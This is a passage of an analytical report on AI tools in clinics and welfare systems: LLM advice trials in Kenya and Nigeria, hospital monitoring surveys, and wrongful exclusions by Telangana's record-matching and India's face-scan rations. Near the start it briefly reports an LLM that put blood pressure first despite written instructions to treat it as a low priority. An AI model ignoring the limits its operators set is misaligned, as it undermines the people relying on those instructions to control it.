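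The academics may have better understood the long-term risk, since untreated high blood pressure can cause a stroke years later, while the on-site doctors may have known that a patient had come about her leg and was unlikely to keep taking blood pressure tablets. Only years of follow-up could show who was right, so the on-site doctors' judgment shouldn't automatically be treated as correct.

The researchers had also told the LLM to treat high blood pressure as a low priority unless there were signs of a severe heart condition. In the published example, it put blood pressure first anyway. The advice was sensible, but a clinic can't rely on written instructions to limit an LLM that sometimes doesn't follow them.

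The disagreement matters for anyone who hopes to supervise remote clinics by reading their records. The academics had the on-site doctor's notes and the test results as well as the worker's plans, which is more than a supervisor in the capital would usually have. They still judged the LLM much more favorably than the doctors who had met the patients did. The Kenyan results fit this pattern, although the better notes there may instead reflect better care whose effects were too small for the trial to detect. In either case, a health ministry shouldn't take better-rated notes as proof that patients are better off.

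### What the laboratory tests added

Laboratory results don't depend on either group's opinion. This table shows how many of the patients with a positive result would have been sent for the right test under each plan:

| Condition | Patients with a positive result | Worker's original plan | Worker's plan after LLM comments | Doctor's plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria | 15 | 13 | 12 | 9 |
| Urinary tract infection | 15 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
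| Anaemia | 49 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

The LLM's comments led workers to drop about 30 malaria tests that would have been negative, which saves money. The study took place in the dry season, when malaria is uncommon, and dropping tests would be riskier in the rainy season. The comments also led workers to add 27 anaemia tests and 15 urine tests, but only one of each was positive. The urine tests cost about 50 cents each, so finding one infection in 15 tests may be worth the money. Finding one case of anaemia in 27 tests is a poor result, because 11% of everyone screened had it.

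The one malaria case that dropped out of the revised plans was the worker's mistake. The LLM's advice was to confirm that the test was positive before giving treatment, but she deleted the test from the plan and left the malaria drug in. A review of the LLM's advice alone would not have found this error.

Across the three conditions, the share of decisions with the wrong treatment barely changed, from 7.4% to 7.0%. This is good evidence that the LLM made little difference to how these clinics treated those conditions, but it doesn't cover other diseases.

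The doctors missed 45 of the 49 anaemia cases, nearly the same number as the workers. A plan closer to the doctor's is therefore not always better, but the researchers' other comparisons depend partly on the assumption that it is.

### How well the workers filtered the advice

The LLM made an average of 3.8 recommendations per patient, although the researchers had asked it to be brief. They used another LLM, GPT-5, to compare each recommendation with the doctor's plan. If followed, 53% of the recommendations would have brought the worker's plan closer to the doctor's, 35% would have taken it further away, and the rest would have had an unclear effect.

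Workers followed about a third of the advice. Of the recommendations they followed, 58% brought their plan closer to the doctor's, which is only slightly better than the 53% they would have achieved by choosing at random. Abaluck and colleagues conclude that the human in the loop is "far from a perfect safeguard". Their averages also allow a breakdown by type of advice:

| Type of recommendation | Followed when it brought the plan closer | Followed when it took the plan further away |
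|---|---|---|
| Prescriptions | 52% | 35% |
| Laboratory tests | 48% | 45% |
| Advice for the patient | 34% | 11% |
| History and examination | 24% | 23% |
| All recommendations | 37% | 34% |

The workers were noticeably better at judging advice about medicines and patient care than at judging advice overall, but they could hardly tell useful tests from useless ones. The overall figure is worse partly because many of the helpful recommendations were to ask the patient another question or do another examination, and workers seldom followed those. GPT-5 may have misclassified some recommendations, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Still, a programme could reasonably let workers judge some kinds of advice themselves and give them firm rules for testing.

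Missing information explains only part of the problem. When the researchers gave the LLM the doctor's account of the patient's symptoms and examination, along with the worker's original plan, its recommendations about tests improved. But it still made more than one recommendation per patient that would have moved the plan further from the doctor's.

The workers' error reports were also an unreliable measure of how often the LLM erred. Workers reported an LLM error in only 0.5% of visits, yet in a survey at the end, 10 of 18 said that the LLM had made errors. They had to write an explanation for each error they reported during a visit, which may have discouraged reporting. A clinic that asks busy staff to fill in a form for each AI mistake could also get a misleadingly low count.

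Human checking failed in different ways in the two countries. Kenyan clinicians often didn't act on warnings that a panel considered sound, while Nigerian workers accepted helpful and unhelpful advice at similar rates. Pressing staff to follow the tool makes more sense for the Kenyan problem than for the Nigerian one, but a manager who sees only how often staff follow the advice can't tell which problem they have.

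### Whether weaker clinics would gain more

Neither study took place under thin oversight. Penda regularly audits its clinics and gives clinicians feedback. The Nigerian clinics train their staff to avoid unnecessary antibiotics and malaria drugs, and the smaller one always has a doctor available by video or phone. Both organisations are private, work in cities and keep electronic records. Workers in the Nigerian study said they would normally have referred 77% of the patients to a doctor, an option that a remote health post may not have.

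Agweyu and colleagues think the high standard of care at Penda left little room for improvement and that the tool might help more in clinics with fewer resources. This is plausible, since the software has more to correct when clinicians make more mistakes.

It is also reasonable to infer that an LLM would help less in weaker clinics. An LLM that comments on notes depends on someone examining the patient and recording the findings, and weaker clinics often have poorer notes. They also have fewer people who can recognise bad advice, and fewer drugs and tests to act on good advice. In Nigeria, doctors found errors in almost two-thirds of the workers' plans, and the LLM's comments removed hardly any of these errors, which suggests that room for improvement is not enough.

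The Nigerian study is a better guide than the Kenyan one to what might happen with less-trained workers. But it used a simple prototype, while Penda had spent more than a year refining its tool, so the two studies can't show whether their results differed because of the workers or the software. Only a trial in public rural clinics, with their usual staff and supplies, would test either inference properly.

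### Rwanda's silent trial

A study in Rwanda comes closer to those conditions. PATH's *New study examines how generative AI can assist community health workers* (2025) announced a "silent" trial, in which an LLM assesses real consultations but the workers never see its answers. *Assessing the potential utility of large language models* (Menon, Shimelash and colleagues, 2025) describes the plan, under which 100 community health workers in two districts record 800 consultations on their phones. Software turns each recording into an English transcript, and GPT-4 uses the transcript to decide whether the patient should go to a health centre. Panels of Rwandan doctors then judge both the LLM's decision and the worker's.

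Unlike the earlier Rwandan test of written answers, this study grades the workers' own judgement. A recording also captures things a worker might leave out of her notes. The doctors will first judge each decision from the transcript alone, then again after learning how the patient was 5 or 14 days later. The study may therefore show how often a decision that looks right from the transcript turns out to be wrong.

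The study can't show whether the LLM would improve patients' health, because nobody acts on its advice. Menon and colleagues also exclude emergencies, so the results will provide little evidence about the patients for whom a wrong decision not to refer would be most dangerous. Transcripts also leave out anything the worker saw but nobody mentioned.

PATH expected results in September 2025 but does not appear to have published them. Rwanda has meanwhile gone ahead with plans to use AI more widely and will test AI tools in more than 50 clinics as part of Horizon1000, according to the Associated Press' *Rwanda to test AI-powered technology in clinics* (2026). Audace Niyonkuru, who runs Digital Umuganda, told the AP that tools that don't work in Kinyarwanda would be a serious barrier to effective care.

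## Surveys and interviews on who monitors AI after deployment

The Kenyan trial could count treatment failures only because research assistants telephoned the patients. A clinic that buys the same software doesn't get the assistants. To learn whether anyone does this kind of follow-up in ordinary use, researchers have mostly relied on interviews with developers in poorer countries and questionnaires sent to American hospitals.

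### What monitoring requires

Suppose workers at a rural health post use a phone app, run by a company abroad, that advises on children with fever. In March the company switches to a new model, which gives better advice overall but misses pneumonia in infants more often than the old one.

Monitoring a health worker's app after deployment requires a log of what the worker typed, what the app answered, which version answered and what the worker did next. If the health post has only a paper register of diagnoses and drugs, nobody can tell later which of them the app suggested. The company may have a better log, because the questions pass through its servers, but it won't know whether the worker followed the advice. The health ministry may have no right to see that log unless it asked for that right in the contract.

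Someone also has to find out what was really wrong with each child, perhaps from a hospital X-ray or a phone call a week later, and match it to the advice. Matching may be impossible if the hospital keeps its own paper register and spells the child's name differently.

Even a rich hospital can lose a lot of audit data when linking records. *Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models* describes an audit of a Stanford model that picks out patients for advance care planning, a conversation about the care they would want if they became gravely ill. The auditors had 409 usable judgements from clinicians, but only 225 remained after they linked these to the model's predictions and the patients' demographic details. Overall, clinicians agreed with 80% of the model's positive results, but with only 29% among Hispanic or Latino patients whose race was listed as "Other".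 The auditors couldn't reach a conclusion for many other groups because they had fewer than ten patients to calculate from.

An analyst then has to notice the pattern in the infants, which takes some statistical training and the time to look. A worker may notice it first if several of her patients come back sicker, but she needs to know whom to tell. Taylor (2026) writes in *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors* that health care providers in the United States can now report AI errors to ECRI, a patient safety organisation. The health post would need a similar reporting system, run by people who can reach the company. Even then, many errors would go unreported, as in the Nigerian study.

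Finally, somebody needs the power to act. The worker can ignore the app, but only the company can bring back the old model. The ministry can suspend the app if a contract or law allows it, but it may have neither if a charity brought the app in under its own agreement with the company.

### When the model changes from a distance

An app that runs on the company's servers can change overnight without anyone at the health post installing an update or seeing a difference on the screen. Earlier test results may no longer apply, and a worker who had learned the old version's weaknesses may now be watching for the wrong mistakes.

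Such changes could be frequent. One of the nine experts interviewed in 2024 for *Artificial intelligence in prehospital emergency care systems in low- and middle-income countries* said that a much better model came out every three to six months. A company has good reasons to adopt each new model, and a ministry that insisted on the old one would also keep its faults.

A single clinic can't check new versions of a model as fast as the company releases them. Suppose the old version gives harmful advice in 5% of cases and the new one in 10%, and a doctor has time to check ten cases a week. She would need to check about 435 cases from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, which would take ten months per version. If the company changes the model every six months, it will replace each version before she has checked enough cases.

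Fifty such clinics could collect 435 cases in a week if they pooled their results and all used the same version. But the fault in the example affects only infants, so if one patient in ten is an infant, the pooled review would take about nine weeks for each version.

A quicker check is to put the same stored questions to the old and new versions before the switch and have a doctor read only the answers that changed, much like rerunning old X-rays through new tuberculosis software. This works only if the company gives notice and keeps the old model running for a while, and if someone has kept a log of the questions.

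### What developers in poorer countries say

*Human-AI Interaction in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* draws on interviews with 11 researchers and 10 start-up owners or employees. They came from 13 countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East, with no more than three from any one country. The study recruited mainly among people whose projects had funding from Canada's International Development Research Centre.

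The interviewees said that their countries often depend on foreign experts to write ethical guidelines and assess risks, because few people at home have the training. These experts bring knowledge, but the interviewees worried that imported rules, often based on Western priorities, wouldn't fit local health systems. They also worried about who would own the process in the long run. Relying on visiting experts also makes monitoring harder, because an expert who assesses the fever app before its launch has probably gone home by the time the model changes.

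One interviewee said, "We're mostly reacting to problems as they come up," and added that there was no structured system to monitor AI before deployment. The remark is therefore mainly about checks before launch and is only indirect evidence about monitoring afterwards, although an institution with no system for testing a tool in advance probably has none for monitoring it later. Staff may also react to fewer problems than the quote suggests, since they seldom hear about missed cases.

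Where institutions had no system, some developers relied on their own judgement. One said that the country had no legislation on the ethical use of AI, so "I have come up with my principles." Even if those principles are good, another developer may have different ones, and a patient has no way to know which apply.

The interviewees' comments about regulators were bleak:

- A Kenyan interviewee compared innovators to runners at the ten-kilometre mark while regulators were just starting.
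- An interviewee described Mexico as having no law on AI. A company could get approval abroad to look credible at home, or simply launch, because no authority would stop it.
- Some agencies applied rules written for hardware to software, which caused confusion and delay.
- One developer who offered to train regulators found that many of them didn't know who was responsible for AI. It took six or seven months to get a single agency to start talking.

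The last complaint fits what happened in the Kenyan trial, where the medical device regulator decided that AI Consult fell outside its remit. The offer of training could help, because regulators need someone to explain the technology and developers understand it. But a company that teaches a regulator which risks to look for has little reason to dwell on the risks of its own product.

The study interviewed no regulators, so all of this comes from people whom they would regulate. Developers have an obvious motive to call officials slow, and some also complained that ethics committees were too cautious. The admission that nobody would stop a developer from launching an untested product is easier to believe because it is less self-serving. The study itself leans towards regulation, since HealthAI, which conceived it, exists partly to promote the regulation of medical AI. The description of Mexico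 comes from one person, so it can't stand in for a survey of Mexican law.

According to the study, WHO guidance from 2021 calls for inclusive, transparent governance that suits the local setting, and for developers to create AI systems with the people who will use them. The WHO and UNESCO also stress that countries need training and systems of accountability to put global principles into practice. A ministry could agree with all of this and still have nobody assigned to check a fever app after an update.

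Published research contains little information about what happens after a pilot ends. *Artificial intelligence in surgical care within low-income and middle-income countries* (Duraisaminathan Valli, Tingle and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 475 studies, nearly two-thirds of them from China and only five from low-income countries. Only 12 involved tools used with real patients, mostly in pilots or trials, and those studies included little information on who maintained the tools afterward.

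### How many American hospitals test their models

The numbers are much better in the United States, where the American Hospital Association surveys hospitals about their technology. In *Health Affairs*, Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota and colleagues analysed the 2023 answers from 2,425 hospitals. *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* (2025), from the Association of Health Care Journalists, reports that 65% of the hospitals used predictive models, which estimate things like a patient's risk of getting worse or of missing an appointment. Of those hospitals, 61% had tested the models' accuracy on their own patients and 44% had tested for bias.

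Those percentages seem to count only hospitals that tested all or most of their models. ONC, the US government's health technology office, gives nearly the same figures for that group in its report on the survey. It also reports that 80% of hospitals had tested at least a few models for accuracy and 73% for bias. The lower bias figure therefore doesn't mean that more than half of hospitals ignored bias altogether.

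By 2024, the share that tested all or most models had risen to 71% for accuracy and 57% for bias. The survey also asked about monitoring after launch for the first time, and 58% said they did this for all or most models. The breakdown by type of hospital appears to use the same measure:

| Hospitals using predictive AI, 2024 | Tested for accuracy | Tested for bias | Monitored after launch |
|---|---|---|---|
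| Urban | 75% | 61% | 62% |
| Rural | 60% | 50% | 51% |
| 400 beds or more | 74% | 61% | 65% |
| Fewer than 100 beds | 65% | 52% | 53% |
| Critical access (very small and remote) | 59% | 47% | 47% |
| Part of a hospital system | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Independent | 41% | 31% | 38% |

Rural and small hospitals do worse, but belonging to a larger organisation seems to matter more than location. A rural hospital in a chain can use analysts at the chain's headquarters, while an independent one has to hire its own. The gap between hospital systems and independent hospitals also grew between 2023 and 2024, as accuracy testing rose from 66% to 76% in systems and fell from 44% to 41% in independents. The fall may be due to chance or to hospitals that had only just adopted AI, but independents clearly didn't improve as systems did.

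Nong and colleagues found more local testing in hospitals with high operating margins. They suggest that other hospitals may skip it because of the cost, because they lack technical staff or financial incentives, or because they think the risk is low or believe that nobody requires it.

Independent hospitals are much less likely than hospitals in systems to use predictive AI (37% against 86%). About 23 of every 100 independent hospitals use it without reporting that they monitor all or most of their models, compared with about 33 of every 100 hospitals in systems. Although independent hospitals that use AI are more likely to neglect monitoring, poorly monitored AI is somewhat more common among hospitals in systems because more of them use AI.

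Many rural hospitals use the AI models that their electronic records supplier provides. KGOU's *AI use is growing in healthcare* (2026) reports that Brian Whitacre, an economist at Oklahoma State University, found rural hospitals almost twice as likely to use the supplier's models as to build their own or hire another developer. Testing also varies by supplier. In ONC's figures, 80% of hospitals with the leading supplier tested most or all of their models for accuracy, compared with 52% of other hospitals. Perhaps the leading supplier makes testing easier, or richer hospitals tend to buy its system.

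A small hospital can also have too few patients to test an AI model properly, even if its staff are willing. Researchers haven't filled this gap. *Gaps in artificial intelligence research for rural health in the United States* covers 14 studies of predictive AI, only one of which tested a model somewhere other than where its data came from.

### What a local check can find

Hospitals were less likely to evaluate models for billing and outpatient follow-up than models for clinical care, perhaps because the administrative ones seem harmless. The Association of Health Care Journalists gives a counterexample from the University of California, San Francisco's health system. A scheduling tool predicted which patients would miss their appointments, partly from their ethnicity, financial class and body mass index, and double-booked their slots. If both patients came, each got less time with the clinician.

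Clinicians in San Francisco saw the danger in the scheduling tool, and the health system chose to offer patients who were likely to miss appointments flexible times, video visits and help with transport or childcare. The tool might have passed an accuracy test, since its predictions could have been right. The harm came from how the tool used those predictions, and only people who knew the patients could see that. San Francisco has such people and some time for them to consider the question, but a 25-bed hospital with the same tool may not.

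### Generative AI arrived faster than the checks

The questions about testing in these surveys covered only predictive models. Hospitals have since quickly adopted generative AI, which writes text such as visit notes and replies to patients. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) found that 32% of hospitals used it in 2024. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that 77% did a year later. Part of the increase comes from a broader definition, because the later survey also counted tools outside the electronic record. Counting only tools inside the record, the figure was still 61%.

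Hospitals with the most thorough checks were slower to adopt generative AI than some with fewer checks. Everson and colleagues looked at three practices: testing for accuracy, testing for bias and monitoring after launch. Of the hospitals that did all three for most of their predictive models, 40% already used generative AI in 2024 and another 40% planned to within a year. Of those that did only one, 61% already used it. A third of hospitals with predictive models did none of the three for most models, and 28% of that group, or about one in 11 of all hospitals with predictive models, already used generative AI.

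Critical access hospitals may deserve the most attention. After adjusting for size, ownership and other differences, Richwine and colleagues found that these hospitals were eight percentage points less likely than others to have adopted predictive AI, but not significantly less likely to have adopted generative AI. In 2024, fewer than half of the critical access hospitals with predictive models had monitored most of those models. Nobody has published comparable figures for their generative tools, and errors in AI-written visit notes are harder to count than wrong predictions.

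KFF Health News' *Patients Wary of Governments, Companies Pushing AI as a Rural Healthcare Solution* reports that states are spending part of a $50 billion federal rural health programme on AI, and that it is unclear how well they will track the results. There is some pressure to monitor AI. HIT Consultant (2026) reports that the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, launched a certification for responsible AI in June 2026 that includes monitoring. The certification is voluntary, so the hospitals that apply will probably be those that already meet most of its requirements.

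The same lack of monitoring would be more dangerous in a health post, which has no doctor or laboratory to expose an error.

### Reported monitoring and real monitoring

Only about half of American hospitals answered the 2024 survey. ONC weighted the answers to adjust for differences in size, ownership and region, but it couldn't adjust for how diligent hospitals are. If hospitals that don't test their AI were also less likely to respond, the true rates of testing are lower than the survey suggests.

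ONC reports that 79% of hospitals monitored at least a few models after launch and 18% answered "don't know", which leaves only about 3% who said they monitored none. One person answered for each hospital, typically the chief information officer, who should know the most about its technology. Where that person didn't know, somebody in another department may well have been monitoring the models. Yet only 3% of hospitals failed to name anyone accountable for evaluating their models, and 74% named more than one person or group. These groups could check each other's work, as separate teams do in a bank, or each could assume that another is doing the job.

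TechTarget's *AI testing, validation common but inconsistent across healthcare providers* describes interviews with 27 American health care leaders in May and June 2026. Of those whose organisations had bought AI from outside companies, 92% said they evaluated it, but only 44% of all the leaders had a dedicated place to test it. Some leaders used "validation" to mean checking that a tool worked smoothly in the daily routine, while others meant tracking its accuracy, bias and safety over time. The percentages are rough because there were only 27 interviews, but differences in what people mean by such terms probably affect the larger surveys too.

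None of these surveys included a question on whether monitoring had ever caught a mistake. It would be more useful to ask a hospital when it last found a fault in an AI tool, how long the fault had been there and what the staff did about it. If a hospital has monitored 20 models for three years without finding a fault, either its models are exceptionally good or its monitoring is inadequate.

The American survey gave examples of testing for accuracy and bias but none of monitoring after launch, so each hospital decided for itself what counted as monitoring. By that standard, the health post with the fever app could say it monitors the app if someone counts each month how often the workers open it.

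## Case reports from outside health care

Some governments use automated systems to decide who gets food rations or cash. Mistakes in these systems are easier to notice than mistakes in a clinic, because a family that loses its rice knows at once, while a patient with the wrong diagnosis may never find out. Getting an official to correct the mistake can be much harder than noticing it. In two cases in India, people went without food they were entitled to even though someone on site knew the system was wrong.

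### How Samagra Vedika links records

The state of Telangana, in southern India, sells rice and other staples cheaply to poor families. To qualify, a family must earn less than 150,000 rupees a year (about $1,800) in the countryside or 200,000 in a city. It must not own a four-wheeled vehicle or a business such as a shop, and no member can have a regular job. Officials used to check eligibility by visiting homes and inspecting documents.

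In 2016 the Indian state of Telangana began using Samagra Vedika in its food programme, at first as a pilot. Posidex Technologies had built the system for the Hyderabad police. It combines as many as 30 government databases, according to the Pulitzer Center's *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India's Telangana* (2024), an investigation with Al Jazeera. If the system finds a car that seems to belong to a family, it marks the family ineligible.

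The databases spell names and addresses in different ways, so the software has to estimate which records belong to the same person. Amnesty International (2024) describes the usual method, entity resolution, in three steps:

1. The software cleans the data, discards pairs of records that clearly don't match and groups similar ones. Telangana had more than 380 million records, which make about 70 quadrillion possible pairs, far too many to compare.
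2. It compares the remaining pairs by name and address and, where available, date of birth, phone number and father's name. A machine-learning model then scores how likely each pair is to be the same person.
3. It joins the pairs that score above a threshold into one profile.

A low threshold joins the records of different people with similar names, so a poor family can be wrongly listed as owning a stranger's car. With a high threshold, the software misses some car owners, who continue to receive subsidized rice. Amnesty International argues that the state has a financial reason to prefer a low threshold, because it must find fraud to justify the cost of the system. That is plausible, but the state has not published the threshold or the code.

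### Bismillah Bee's car

Bismillah Bee, a 67-year-old widow in Hyderabad, peels garlic for a living and shares three rooms with 12 relatives. The state cancelled her food card in 2016, held her renewal application for four years and rejected it in 2021 on the grounds that her husband owned a car. Her husband, Syed Ali, was a rickshaw puller who was ill with cancer at the time. Samagra Vedika had wrongly matched him with a car owner named Syed Hyder Ali.

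A local nonprofit, ASEEM, helped Bee find the car's registration number and its real owner. Officials then accepted that the algorithm had made an error but refused her again, saying her family's income was too high. The Pulitzer Center reports that it wasn't. When the article appeared in January 2024, she had been without rations for more than seven years.

Telangana did have a human in the loop. Officials could overrule the software, but they had to give reasons and evidence to do so, while they could accept its result without giving either. This extra work would discourage even officials who distrusted the software from overruling it. Automation bias may also have played a part.

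Going to court didn't get people food quickly either. Maher Bee, whose husband can't drive because polio paralysed one of his legs, applied for a card in 2018. Officials rejected her application in 2021 on the grounds that she had a four-wheeler. In November 2023 the state's High Court declared her eligible, but she had to wait until the state next issued cards. The Reporters' Collective says that the court found that two of the women who had sued were eligible, and that both still had to wait.

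Few families could do what these women did. To challenge the match, Bismillah Bee had to learn why the state had refused her and then trace a stranger's car. SQ Masood, who works for ASEEM, says people used to get answers from local officials, but now the officials don't know the reasons either.

### What the cancelled cards show

Between 2014 and 2019, Telangana cancelled more than 1.86 million food cards and rejected 142,086 new applications. South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards* (2024) attributes about 2 million deletions to the Samagra Vedika system. That figure is almost certainly too high, because the count starts two years before the food programme began using the system. The Caravan reports that the state cancelled cards after linking them to Aadhaar, India's biometric identity number, and that it told the High Court most were bogus or duplicates. Nobody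 has published how many of the cancellations came from Samagra Vedika.

Masood challenged the cancellations in court. The High Court dismissed his case because the COVID-19 lockdown had ended, but the Supreme Court of India ordered the state to verify in the field all the cards it had cancelled under central government directives from 2016 (*S Q Masood vs State Of Telangana*, 2022). *You Cannot Cancel Before Verification* (Chowdhury, 2022) quotes the judges telling the state that this was "not a luxury litigation". The order records the complaint that 1.9 million cards were cancelled without a hearing for the people who held them. It doesn't mention an algorithm, though The News Minute reports that Masood's lawyer blamed one. The judges' objection applies to any method of cancellation.

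The state received 491,899 applications for verification. By July 2022 it had processed 205,734 and approved 15,471, or 7.5%. The Pulitzer Center concludes that officials had wrongly rejected at least 7.5% of the cards, but the figures don't quite support "at least". The true rate may be lower, because people who knew they were eligible had more reason to apply, and some applicants may have become poor enough only after losing their cards. It may also be higher, because some eligible people probably never heard about the verification, and officials may have wrongly refused others a second time.

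If the 15,471 were the only mistakes, fewer than 1% of the 1.86 million cancellations were wrong. If the 7.5% applied to all the cancellations, about 140,000 families lost food they were entitled to. The true number could be between these figures or outside them. Parasa (2024) cites a newspaper report that verification restored only about 983 cards, but this may cover just the district of Medchal, where the state had cancelled 95,040.

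The state has said that the system attaches a vehicle or house to the wrong person in less than 5% of cases, and that it has corrected most of these errors. After the investigation, Jayesh Ranjan, the senior official in charge of information technology, told South First that it filtered out up to 95% of spurious applications. Both figures could be true of a system that treats poor families badly. Suppose 100,000 families have cards and 3,000 of them own a car:

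| Invented example | Car owners found | Families wrongly tagged | Wrong tags as a share of all families | Wrong tags as a share of cancellations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low threshold | 2,850 (95%) | 2,000 | 2% | 41% |
| High threshold | 2,400 (80%) | 200 | 0.2% | 8% |

The low threshold meets both of the state's standards, yet two in five cancellations are wrong. It finds 450 more car owners than the high threshold does, but it also takes food from 1,800 more families who have no car. If the state reports only that it found 95% of car owners and wrongly tagged 2% of families, the low threshold can look like a success.

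Ranjan also said that the old inspections depended on officials' discretion and led to corruption. This concern is serious, because an official who visits a family and decides whether to approve it can demand a bribe. But Ranjan's claim that the investigation had found "a single case" of wrongful exclusion is untrue. The Supreme Court petition listed about ten such cases, and the journalists visited three of those families and confirmed that the system had tagged them wrongly.

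Amnesty International tried to measure the error rate. The state had refused to release the code because the company had rights over it, so the researchers planned to feed invented records into EntityMatch, the Posidex product on which Samagra Vedika is based. They gave up after a year because the software cost too much. Even a successful test would have missed any changes Posidex had made for Telangana.

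The state has issued more than 1.6 million new food cards since January 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *Telangana CM Reddy launches smart ration cards for 10.5 million families*. The total doesn't show how many went to families the state had wrongly removed. In July 2026 ASEEM and the Internet Freedom Foundation were still asking the state to carry out the court's order and restore those families' benefits, as South First's *Rights organisations want Telangana to drop ‘illegal’ unified card plan* (2026) reports.

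They were also objecting to a new plan. The New Indian Express' *Telangana CM Revanth Reddy directs officials to roll out 'unified welfare card'* describes a single AI-based profile of each resident's benefits, meant to reduce delays, find ineligible people and "minimise human interface". In one proposed use, a death certificate would automatically update the pension database. This would save money and spare relatives some paperwork, but a wrong match could stop a living person's pension. *How to hold algorithms accountable in India* (Rebelo, 2025) reports that a family database in the northern state of Haryana marked living people as dead.

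Telangana already has a safer procedure. When the central government flagged 96,240 of the state's ration cards as suspicious in 2025, state officials began a verification drive, UNI reports. If they visit the families before cancelling any cards, a family flagged by a bad match will keep its rice, and the mistake will take up only an official's time.

### Face scans at village nutrition centres

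India's anganwadi centres give food to pregnant women, nursing mothers and young children, mostly through local women who know them. Since July 2025, centre workers have had to scan a woman's face with a government app, Poshan Tracker, before handing over her take-home ration. The app compares the scan with a stored photograph.

BOOM's *AI Facial Recognition Is Denying Food To Pregnant Women Across India* describes a worker who gets the message "Face not matched" and asks a woman to remove her headscarf, wipe her forehead and stand nearer the light. The match takes ten minutes. In another BOOM report, a worker suggests a woman pull her scarf over her head, because she wore it that way in the stored photograph. Some women never get a match because pregnancy, illness or age has changed their faces since the photograph, which may be years old.

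Connectivity causes separate problems. According to South First, the ministry that runs the programme says the app can match faces offline and that workers have five days to upload what they record. This should help when the signal fails on distribution day, but not when a woman's face doesn't match. The app also requires a working phone and someone who can use it. South First (2025) quotes a worker in Karnataka whose old phone freezes whenever she opens the app. A writer for Scroll visited a forest reserve where only one of six workers used the app herself. Husbands or sons used it for the others, and one husband had to climb a hill to upload the data.

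It is not clear whether a worker may override a failed match. PWOnlyIAS's *Facial Recognition in Welfare* states that she can't, even if she has checked the woman's identity herself, but PWOnlyIAS is a site for people preparing for civil service exams, so this is weak evidence of the rules. Down To Earth's *Mandatory facial recognition for women’s nutrition scheme sparks fears of exclusion* reports that the government did update the app to enforce the facial recognition requirement.

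Some workers work around the system anyway. Shyamla Devi, who runs a centre in the state of Jharkhand, told BOOM that she had instructions to remove at least four children because the app repeatedly failed to match their mothers. She still feeds them from whatever the centre receives for the others. This is kind and probably common, but each child gets less food and the official count omits the four children.

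The government argues that the scans stop people from claiming food under false names and hold workers to account. The Press Information Bureau adds that Poshan Tracker replaced 11 paper registers. A scan at delivery could also protect a woman from a worker who records her ration as delivered and sells it, though not from one who hands over only half of it. But BOOM reports that the ministry has published no figures on how much fraud the system has prevented and has not disclosed whether anyone tested its accuracy on pregnant women.

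By the end of 2025, 27.9 million of the roughly 47.3 million people eligible for take-home rations had received them through face recognition, according to The New Indian Express' *Over 52% eligible beneficiaries receive Take-Home Ration using facial recognition system*. The government reports this as 52.68%, although the two counts give 59%. Neither percentage measures how often the technology fails, because some of the remaining people may have received food without a scan and others may not have come. The failure rate can't be calculated unless the ministry publishes how many eligible people tried and how many the app rejected. If the app rejected only 1% of the 47.3 million, about 470,000 people would get their rations only if a worker was willing to break the rules.

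### Finding the part that failed

A ration shop in Hyderabad could not recognise the fingerprints of anyone in Ali Bin Hussain's family. This looked like a scanner fault until the shopkeeper eventually told them that the state had cancelled their card. A better scanner would not have helped, and people who blame "the algorithm" for every lost ration similarly mistake the cause.

| What happened | Main cause | What would have helped |
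|---|---|---|
| Samagra Vedika confused Syed Ali with Syed Hyder Ali | Matching software | A home visit before the decision |
| Officials kept refusing Bismillah Bee after she found the car's owner | Policy and its enforcement | An independent appeal with a deadline |
| The app rejected a mother because her photograph was old | Old records, and software that couldn't cope with them | A new photograph and a temporary override |
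| A worker's phone froze | Equipment | A better phone or a paper record |
| A child had no birth certificate that the government accepted | Records and policy | Enrolment through a parent |

The last row is about Ruhi, a four-year-old in Jharkhand, and comes from BOOM's *India’s Facial Recognition Drive On Hungry Children Is Erasing Them*. The programme allows a child without an Aadhaar number to enrol with a parent's, but the app didn't recognise Ruhi's mother, and Ruhi couldn't get her own number without the certificate. She might still have been able to enrol if she had faced only one of these problems.

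It is also easy to blame the wrong software. A researcher working with BOOM found Google's ML Kit in Poshan Tracker, and BOOM reported that Google's technology was deciding who could eat. Google replied that ML Kit can't identify individuals. It detects whether a picture contains a face, so other software must compare that face with the stored photograph. The ministry could settle the matter by naming that software.

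Faulty records can exclude people even when no AI is involved. India Development Review describes a farmer in Jharkhand who discovered that his Aadhaar number had been attached to his wife's ration card. The ration dealer turned him away because her name appeared twice, a problem that a more accurate face scan wouldn't have fixed.

### Phone data and cash aid in Togo

Automated selection can also identify poor people whom officials have no practical way to find. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Togo wanted to send cash to its poorest rural residents but had no register of them. Working with the charity GiveDirectly and a group of researchers, the government used satellite images and survey data to choose the 100 poorest cantons (small local districts). A machine-learning model then estimated how poor each mobile subscriber there was from patterns of phone use. The researchers had trained the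 model on the phone records of people whose living standards they knew from a survey. The people selected received the money on their phones, without a visit from an official.

In a 2022 evaluation in *Nature*, Emily Aiken, Joshua Blumenstock and colleagues measured exclusion errors, meaning poor people whom the programme should have selected but didn't. The phone method made 4–21% fewer of these errors than the geographic methods the government had considered, but 9–35% more than methods that need a full register of households, which Togo didn't have.

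These are relative differences. If choosing by area missed 60 of every 100 people in the target group, reducing that number by 21% would still leave out about 47. People without a phone couldn't benefit at all, and a woman whom the model wrongly classed as too well off would have found it hard to dispute an estimate based on her calls. But choosing by area would have missed even more people, and they would have had no easier way to object.

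A mistake in Togo left a poor person without new money, while a mistake in Telangana took away food that a family already relied on. A government can reasonably accept more errors when it is handing out emergency aid in a hurry than when it is cancelling a ration card. Telangana's government had no such urgency in Bismillah Bee's case, since it took years to answer her.

### Why few cases come to light

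The Togo researchers could estimate how many people the system missed because they had survey data on living standards that didn't depend on its decisions. Case reports don't include such data. Bee's case proves that Samagra Vedika could confuse two men and that officials could keep refusing her after they knew about the mistake, but it can't show how often this happened. Journalists and lawyers look for people a system has harmed, so even 50 such cases would not give a rate.

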